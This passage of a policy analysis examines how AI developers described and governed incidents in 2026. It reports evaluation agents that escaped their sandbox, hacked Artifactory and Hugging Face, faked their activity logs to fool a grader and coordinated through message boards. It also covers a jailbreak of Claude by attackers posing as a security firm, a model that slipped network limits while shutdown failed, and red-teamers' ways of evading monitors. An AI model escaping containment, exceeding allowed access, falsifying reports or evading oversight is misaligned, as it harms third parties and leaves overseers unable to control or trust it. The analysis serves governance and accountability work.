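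The bill would therefore bring more accidents to the government's attention, but it would also give developers a new reason to describe incidents as "misuse". The choice of description matters less under SB 53, mainly because so few incidents qualify for reporting. Arnold and Llerena, who write for the Institute for Law & AI, suggest having developers report events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. Such a rule could cover the break-in under either description, and nobody would have to determine what the model was doing before filing a report.

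The clause on deception makes the real break-in harder to classify than the invented one. New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same definition as California's (the European Union uses a different one), so the classification matters beyond one state. Arnold and Llerena analyzed the clause in July and thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but nobody outside the company could yet tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They found it hardest to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, since the break-in had injured nobody and cost little.

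California's law excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so KQED went further than the text when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena doubted that the exclusion covered an unplanned attack on a real company.

The evidence of deception grew stronger in August, when METR and Redwood Research reported the falsified results. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes these as agents faking parts of their own activity logs. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated grader, and a lawyer could argue that a grader is neither a control nor a monitor. OpenAI also said that month that its models now present the possibility of loss of control, which makes it harder to deny an increase in risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI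 wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says flatly that the incident did not trigger the law. The answer looks less certain on the August evidence, although a developer acting in good faith could still have concluded that it had nothing to report.

OpenAI went public within two days of the alert that led it to discover what had happened, which is faster than either text requires. The FRONTIER Act bill might have made more difference earlier in the summer. If "loss of control" covers a model that escapes its test environment, OpenAI would have had to report the Artifactory takeover that its staff discovered on 5 July by about 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. A report would not have stopped the tests by itself, but somebody outside OpenAI would have known about them.

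Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill does much to limit how a developer describes an incident. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement", and it exempts the report from public records requests. It also forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. That might cover a company that falsely blamed a hacker. It would be much harder to use against a company that emphasized a software flaw and said little about the model, because every sentence could be true. The equivalent ban in the federal bill is narrower. It applies to the report a developer publishes when it deploys a model, so it doesn't cover a blog post about an accident.

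### OpenAI's account from July to November

The first public account of the break-in mistakenly, but in good faith, described it as misuse. Hugging Face published it on 16 July, before anyone had connected the agents to OpenAI, and wrote of an "attacker" who "was bound by no usage policy". Its staff had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the safety filters could not tell a defender from an intruder and blocked them. They instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with openly available weights, on their own machines. Still assuming misuse, Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready. If OpenAI had stayed silent, people might have remembered the break-in as a case of filters hampering defenders, and few would have asked how a developer runs its tests.

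OpenAI corrected the record on 21 July in a post titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". It said plainly that its own models had caused the incident, but it used the vocabulary of computer security. It called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It mentioned alignment only in the list of things it would improve. OpenAI also invited security teams to apply for access to its models, and ended the post with a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive.

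"Hyperfocused" is a generous description of the behaviour. It suggests a diligent worker who went too far, which doesn't fit well with agents that were mostly trying to find out how to fool a grader. However, OpenAI had been investigating for only two days and called its findings preliminary. The lack of time explains the mistake about the agents' goal better than it explains the word "partner".

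On 21 July, OpenAI referred to "an even more capable pre-release model". It revised this description on 28 July, saying that the model was an internal research prototype never meant for the public, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. The correction reassured customers and was also relevant to OpenAI's framework, whose requirements for a model rated "High" apply before release.

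Several critics called the July post publicity. Hutchins told Straight Arrow that it was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, thought the post made both companies look too good, with OpenAI showing off a frightening capability while presenting itself as responsible. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher in Bavaria, objected to the idea that the model had gone "rogue". Klingebiel said OpenAI was in effect telling people to blame the model instead of admitting that it had botched an experiment.

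The critics were right that the post also served as an advertisement, but the outside investigation confirmed that the break-in was real. Hutchins never denied this, but complained that OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards, built a poor sandbox and failed to monitor it. OpenAI later conceded much of this criticism.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists facts that people could use to play the event down: OpenAI had switched off some guardrails, it may have set the test up badly, and models had been cheating on tests for years. The essay accepts these facts but argues that anyone who denies that a misaligned AI went rogue has missed the point. That seems right about the cause, but Klingebiel's objection still stands, because the developer of a misaligned model can also be careless.

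In early August, OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas that the models had worked together through message boards (Fortune, 2026). On 26 August the company changed how it described the incident, writing that the models "took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and that the incident "should never have occurred". It called the event a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. In July it had written that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", without mentioning the earlier warning signs that its August report described.

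The August post is the much better account, and OpenAI had something to lose by publishing it. But it also presented an accident at one company as partly a warning about everyone else's models. OpenAI wrote that many other models, including open ones, would soon be as capable, that the risks called for "the attention of the whole industry", and that other people might use such abilities deliberately.

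OpenAI relied on the same idea when California sued. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, Boone reports. Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own within days of OpenAI's, which partly supports his point, but the suit was about what OpenAI had done about the problem and what it had told the public. By November OpenAI fully accepted that the models' behaviour had caused the accident, but it disputed that the developer was to blame.

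### Blaming the nearest person

There was no user to blame at Hugging Face, but there is in many other incidents. Research on older kinds of automation suggests that people then tend to blame the human, even one who had little control over the automated system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such cases. The human absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the machine and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

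Elish uses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people, as an example in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The autopilot switched itself off after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, then made fatal mistakes. Press coverage focused on those mistakes more than on a design that left pilots out of practice and then handed them control in an emergency. Boeing similarly emphasized the pilots' role when it first explained the 737 MAX crashes.

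The clearest parallel in AI is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In a November court filing, OpenAI said the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). It cited terms of use that forbid users from bypassing its safety measures and require parental consent for minors, and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT in the way it was built to act.

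Three months earlier, on the day the family sued, OpenAI had published a post acknowledging that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The post describes a malfunction, which is compatible with misuse by the user, and defendants in American courts routinely plead every defence they have. Still, OpenAI cited the user's misuse when it faced damages, after telling the public about a weakness in the model.

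In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising the subject of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said that somebody, whom it did not name, had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's instructions, against company policy. It promised to publish the instructions and to stop employees changing them without review. This resembles Elish's pattern, although an employee who rewrites the instructions has much more control than a pilot whose autopilot has just switched off.

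In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Musk first said that it had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put part of the blame on users. A few days later xAI blamed an update to code that feeds instructions to the bot, and stressed that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". It said that for 16 hours old instructions had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts. xAI was thus describing a malfunction, but not one in the model, its main product. xAI had written the instructions itself, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

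Anthropic's report of November 2025 gives the strongest example of an incident that seems to be correctly described as misuse. The company said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and had got into a small number of them. The hackers told Claude that it worked for a security firm doing defensive tests, and they split the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making a handful of decisions in each attack. "Misuse" is the right word because people chose the targets, but a simple lie also got past Claude's training to refuse such work, and a safety framework should have to address that failure too.

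The Claude case drew little policy response. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the victims and improved its detection. Senator Chris Murphy called for AI regulation to become an immediate national priority, and the House Homeland Security Committee called Anthropic to a hearing in December. Congress passed no binding law on developers. Four weeks after the report, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, but the legislature had passed it in June, before the attacks came to light.

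The case fits the theory that describing an incident as misuse directs attention towards attackers and defenders. Most of the discussion was about China and cyber defence, and nobody in power proposed requiring Anthropic to get permission before releasing its next model. But the case doesn't show that such descriptions prevent regulation, because the White House was hostile to state AI laws well before the report.

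### Whether developers favour misuse accounts

These cases are weak evidence that developers are biased towards describing incidents as misuse. OpenAI in *Raine* and Anthropic in the Claude case both blamed a user, and Anthropic was probably right. xAI blamed an employee and then, after Musk's remark about users, a piece of code. In July 2026 OpenAI volunteered that its own models had attacked another company. It could have kept quiet for longer, since the victim still believed an outside hacker was responsible and did not know which model was involved.

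These developers tend to begin with the most immediate cause, whether a user, an employee or a software flaw, and the management decisions behind it come out later, if at all. In its July post, OpenAI said that it had switched off the filters that block hacking, but presented this as a normal part of testing. It did not say that nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning, or that staff had let the tests resume after an earlier takeover. xAI blamed old code before it discussed who had approved the instructions. When there is no person to blame, developers can blame the model, which was Klingebiel's complaint. This reverses the pattern Elish described, in which people take the blame for machines.

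Five well-known episodes are a small and unrepresentative sample. Misuse tends to become public because it usually has a victim outside the company and often a police investigation, so the public record would lean towards misuse even if every company described every incident honestly. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), says companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm third parties, while those inside a lab's own systems can stay hidden. An OpenAI employee told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 in public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is right, the undisclosed incidents are malfunctions,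 and any count based on company statements understates the number of malfunctions.

### Who could check a developer's account

The victim of a break-in has only some of the evidence. Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack from its logs but could not determine from them whose agents were responsible or what the agents were trying to do. Only the developer had the agents' written reasoning.

After OpenAI gave them access, researchers from METR and Redwood Research corrected the company's explanation of the motive, which is a good argument for this kind of outside review. But OpenAI had invited them and they worked on agreed terms. A developer with more to hide could decline to invite anyone.

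Employees can also contradict their company's account, and SB 53 protects some who report dangers. They are better able to reveal that an incident happened than to establish its cause, unless they can take the records with them.

State attorneys general can demand documents without a company's consent. California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September 2026, and later alleged that the company had produced little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, as Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Attorneys general may also lack technical staff. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a press release on behalf of 15 states, says that OpenAI "released an experimental artificial intelligence model" in July.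 OpenAI had released no such model, and the mistake obscures the main difficulty, that the danger arose before release.

Arnold and Llerena want authorities to have investigative powers for serious incidents, because nobody can list in advance everything an investigator will need to ask. Their questions after the break-in included how hard the sandbox was to escape, what incentives the test gave the models, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. The answers would help show how much of the accident came from the model and how much from the company's choices. The FRONTIER Act bill would partly substitute for these powers by requiring the largest developers to give a licensed auditor access to unredacted records, staff and systems, far more than METR and Redwood Research had. Each developer would choose its own auditor from those licensed.

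## What developers changed and asked for after the accident

OpenAI changed how it trains and tests models within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, although no law required it to. By September it was also asking Congress for mandatory rules. A second escape that month showed that the changes had fixed only part of the problem, which makes them a weaker argument for leaving developers to govern themselves than a full fix would have been.

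### OpenAI's pauses and new safeguards

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models from working in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then let work resume case by case. In August it disclosed a longer, two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

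The accident was not the only reason for the new safeguards, which OpenAI told reporters were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 7 August it had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the break-in, might be "Critical" in cybersecurity, the rating at which OpenAI's framework committed it to a halt. OpenAI's own rule therefore did slow it down, which counts in favour of self-governance, although some Astra training continued in environments that met new security requirements.

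OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring, which had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that examine the model's actions and reasoning. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the people on call had let a suspicious run continue. OpenAI said the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

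The new system had its first serious public failure on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. Detection had improved a great deal since July, when the agents were loose for days before OpenAI noticed, but OpenAI still couldn't reliably stop a model it had detected.

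OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and abandoned the training run of the model involved. On 28 September it also delayed a product, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence was one of the traits behind the July break-in, so the delay meant OpenAI gave up some revenue, at least for a while, over a danger the accident had exposed.

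In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a remedy for the failed shutdown: a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that stops the models if the system itself goes down. Models must now pass a safety review before they move from research to employee use, and another before public release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Employees can propose that the company disclose an incident, and OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement.

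OpenAI also wants to adopt safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to operate. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". In nuclear power, an outside regulator can reject a safety case, whereas OpenAI's reforms are all still company policy, the lowest level of outside control. OpenAI could abandon them as freely as Anthropic abandoned its implied pledge to pause.

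The reforms also did not bind any other developer. Anthropic, whose model had also broken into other companies, argued in August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary and cited a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some releases but neither was stopping.

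In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, which might make a pause less of a sacrifice. Altman also backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for slower development, and TechSpot reports that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competitors who agree to slow down can look like a cartel, whereas a government could impose the same slowdown on all of them by law. This is a fairly strong argument that self-governance can't solve the problem even when the companies want it to.

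### Outside testers and three dismissals

In a second outside review of OpenAI's controls that autumn, two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored at all when the testing began. The second finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in August that its monitoring had been "especially focused" on frontier training runs and internal use, unless the two accounts refer to different monitors.

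The findings cover the system as it stood on 21 July and do not assess the later reforms. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every such run of its strongest models. Its willingness to give critics access and let them publish is one of the better arguments for self-governance after the accident.

On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In an open letter on 8 October, the three denied mishandling anything. OpenAI replied the next day that they had committed a "significant breach of trust", according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

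ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no further detail. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni, who worked with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

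Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule out of concern for safety. The public can't tell which is closer to the truth, because OpenAI made the rule, investigated the breach and has not published its evidence. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage the cooperation that outside reviews depend on. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, and the three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

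### The campaign for open-weight models

While OpenAI was tightening its controls, much of the industry was organising against a possible US restriction on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's disclosure, 77 organisations signed a letter defending these models, according to PPC Land. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and OpenAI and Google joined after publication. On 27 July Nvidia and dozens of other companies announced the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open tools for cyber defence.

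The accident helped the campaign make its case. Nvidia pointed to Hugging Face's trouble with closed models during the attack and argued that defenders need AI they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the campaign as an attempt to stop the government from cracking down on open models out of fear of more hacking. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) instead identifies the trigger as Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to American performance at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was already weighing action against such models, so the letter might well have appeared without the accident.

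The models that attacked Hugging Face were closed, so a ban on open models would not have stopped them. But Perrigo notes that open models are widely thought to be only three to six months behind closed ones, and that users can sometimes remove their safeguards. Developers of open models also have a particular reason to resist approval before release. An authority can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so a check before release is the only one likely to work for open-weight models.

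Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a 27 July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei opposed a ban on open-weight models but called for "mandatory safety testing" of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Developers would have to test for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, but less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei also disputed the signatories' claim that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. He considered the opposite at least as likely in biology, because an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence took years.

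Perrigo describes this as a call for government testing, though the statement does not specify who would run the tests or what would happen to a model that failed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had gone further in June, before the accident. It proposed giving the government legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, with fines tied to a company's global revenue. Together, the two proposals would let the government order a halt to a release, or approve it in advance if a model had to wait for its test result. Either power would end self-governance over releases, but it is not clear that either would have covered the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

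David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the idea of any regulatory agency as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American state offices that issue driving licences and are known for their queues. He argued that models would wait in line for approval and that China would not accept the same constraints. A columnist in Fortune (2026) replied with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. That left Sacks's point about China unanswered. Amodei had partly conceded that point in July, writing that effective testing would need to be global and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part.

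### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's requests were more closely related to what had gone wrong in July. On 21 August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It also proposed that if a model gets past another organisation's security and materially accesses its systems or confidential information, the developer must promptly notify that organisation in writing. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the July break-in. Under the proposed rule, it would have had to tell Hugging Face, though not necessarily the government.

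The duty to notify victims is compulsory disclosure. The monitoring duty goes a little further, because the law would control part of what the developer does as well as what it discloses. But the developer would still judge whether its model was safe enough to keep training.

On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" before it adjourned, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wanted common testing, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents, all limited to the "handful" of laboratories building the most capable systems. He conceded that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks" and wrote that accountable public standards should replace this "system of private governance".

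Independent assessment would put the proposal at the level of compulsory audit. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists alignment tests that a model would have to pass before deployment. If an outsider ran them, these tests would amount to approval in advance. However, Lehane's post describes such a test only as something OpenAI had introduced for Astra. Lehane did want governments to set "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, but did not propose who would enforce them, so OpenAI's request left it unclear whether self-governance would end.

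### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's proposals looked much weaker as draft legislation. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

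Under the draft bill, independent evaluators would periodically assess developers and their models. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Only a federal judge, not the department, could halt the model (BagheeraAltered, 2026, *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*). The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

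This formally counts as a power to order a halt, because a court could overrule the developer, but in practice the threshold would leave nearly every decision with the company. On 6 July OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over Artifactory, but nobody could have shown a judge that 50 people were in imminent danger. Even the complete break-in, viewed in hindsight, would fall far short of the threshold. Anthropic's June framework referred to a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", without requiring the danger to be imminent. In it, Anthropic also accepted preemption only in return for a federal law at least as strong as the framework.

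Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act bill already before Congress and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to block than it is today. Hashim worried more that passing a weak law would use up the political opportunity for a stronger one. Kingdon's theory makes this a reasonable fear, since Congress rarely returns quickly to a subject it thinks it has dealt with.

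Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that congressional offices had asked what the company's framework would look like as a bill. The draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because its ideas about slowing development were too new to put into legal language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that nobody's draft contains everything they want, but thought it a bad sign that Anthropic would start from such weak terms, since negotiations tend to weaken a bill further. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

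### Why developers asked for rules

Protection from lawsuits is the explanation with the least evidence. Neither Lehane in his post nor Amodei in his statement asked for immunity. A developer that had met a federal standard could cite it in court as proof of reasonable care. OpenAI had reason to expect lawsuits by September, when Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the break-in. This gives OpenAI a motive but doesn't show that it acted on it.

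Critics more often suspect that the large developers want to burden smaller rivals. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models gain when governments scrutinise open ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, an executive, as saying that competitors may not be able to absorb the cost of new safeguards the way OpenAI can. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that the 20 per cent monitoring overhead will raise the barrier to entry.

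But the overhead is a percentage, so it grows with the size of the company. Fixed costs, such as building the monitoring system and keeping security staff on call, would weigh more on small developers, but OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed to exempt them. Anthropic's June framework covered only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, and only models above a set amount of training computation. The rules would therefore affect a startup less than a well-funded challenger approaching the frontier. OpenAI signed the open-weight letter, which also counts against this explanation in its case.

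The wish for a single national rule is the best documented, because OpenAI was pursuing one before the accident. The accident therefore cannot have caused that strategy. While California was still considering its rules, OpenAI sent the state a letter, reported by PYMNTS, asking it to treat developers that signed the European Union's code of practice as compliant. In May, Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) described how Lehane was lobbying state by state for similar laws that Congress could later adopt, a plan he called "reverse federalism". By then OpenAI had already endorsed compulsory audits in Illinois. Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) made the same case on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

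The accident may still have made the companies more alarmed. OpenAI accepted delays and extra costs that no law required, and 1,324 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed "Pacing the Frontier", an appeal to the US government, on 28 July, as Willison reports. Asking for a law, however, carried very little risk for the companies. By mid-September President Trump was dismissing efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" and Congress was in no hurry to act, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). OpenAI endorsed four California bills that month only after the legislature had passed them. A draft that legislators might use is a better test of what a company will accept, and Anthropic's draft was much milder than its public position.

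The accident's influence is clearest in what OpenAI asked for. Its requests included duties to monitor models during training and to notify the victims of a break-in, which directly address what happened in July. But in his September post, Lehane does not mention Hugging Face, and he attributes OpenAI's change of mind about some of the California bills to "the recent jump in capabilities".

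## The White House renews voluntary commitments

The White House chose voluntary oversight before the accident and kept to it afterwards. An executive order from President Trump invited developers to let the federal government review advanced models before release. OpenAI agreed in the first week of June 2026, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026).

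Such a review resembles pre-deployment approval, but developers can decline it, so they do not need a favourable result to go ahead. It is a public commitment, the second of the six levels of outside control. It also would not have covered the research model behind most of the July accident, because OpenAI never meant to release that model. On 29 September, after the break-in, the government chose to ask the companies for another promise rather than extend its oversight to training and internal testing by law.

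### The accord of 29 September

The pact goes by two names. Trump published it on Truth Social as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, a report for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. These are almost certainly the same document, since the date, the six signatories, the four parts and the promise about hacking all match. "Super intelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, but here it is only Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. Trump signed an order the same day to replace the older term with it, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

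OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both joined the 2023 pledges, did not. The text fills about a page, and the fullest account of it is by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It should also make sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
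2. **An internal checking team.** This team establishes whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Somebody independent of the company assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the people who run the controls, receive reports from them and from both sets of auditors, and see that the company fixes what is wrong.

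Duball adds that the staff who oversee the models should have enough power to do the job.

The accident's influence is clearest in the promise about hacking. Mascellino connects that promise to the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed since July. By then, Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered someone else's systems. The accord also covers training, whereas the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) promised safety testing for major public releases.

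The accord sets up layers of oversight inside the company similar to those used in corporate finance, but without a public authority behind them. American companies with publicly traded shares must keep internal controls over their accounts, hire an outside auditor and have an audit committee of independent directors. Congress tightened these duties in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act also made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, with prison as a possible penalty for knowingly certifying false ones, and created a board that inspects the auditors.

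### Whether the four layers would have helped in July

If applied honestly, the accord could have made a difference. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests from which the agents escaped, and a team assigned to check the monitoring or a good outside auditor might have noticed. When researchers from METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring that autumn, they found a similar gap in its coverage of training.

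The board committee addresses a different failure, which is that executives can dismiss internal safety warnings. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had done so months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). With a committee of independent directors, employees could take such warnings to someone other than executives.

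Committees and auditors are slow. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests two days after it discovered the Artifactory takeover, and an auditor who visits periodically would probably have heard about that decision weeks later. Only people inside the company with the authority to keep the tests off could have acted in time, so the commitment to empower oversight staff may matter more than the audits. Two days after the signing, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, although the company denies that their safety concerns were the reason.

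The accord also does little about a developer whose rules are too weak, as OpenAI's probably were in July, because an auditor may check only whether the controls work as designed. The accord's effect therefore depends heavily on how demanding the standards are. The signatories put off setting them and agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

### The December deadlines

In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to be led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knows the financial version of the four layers well.

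On 3 December, the White House said that the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Reuters reported this in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), and the task force is presumably Clayton's. The list of companies was the same as in September, except that it named SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI.

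Companies are due to hire auditors a month before the standards are set, so an auditor hired in December would start work without an agreed minimum to audit against. A company can meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and no date has been given for a finished audit. Four weeks is also little time to find an auditor, because few organisations have examined a frontier developer's controls from the inside. Some of those that have, such as METR, work closely enough with developers that people may question their independence.

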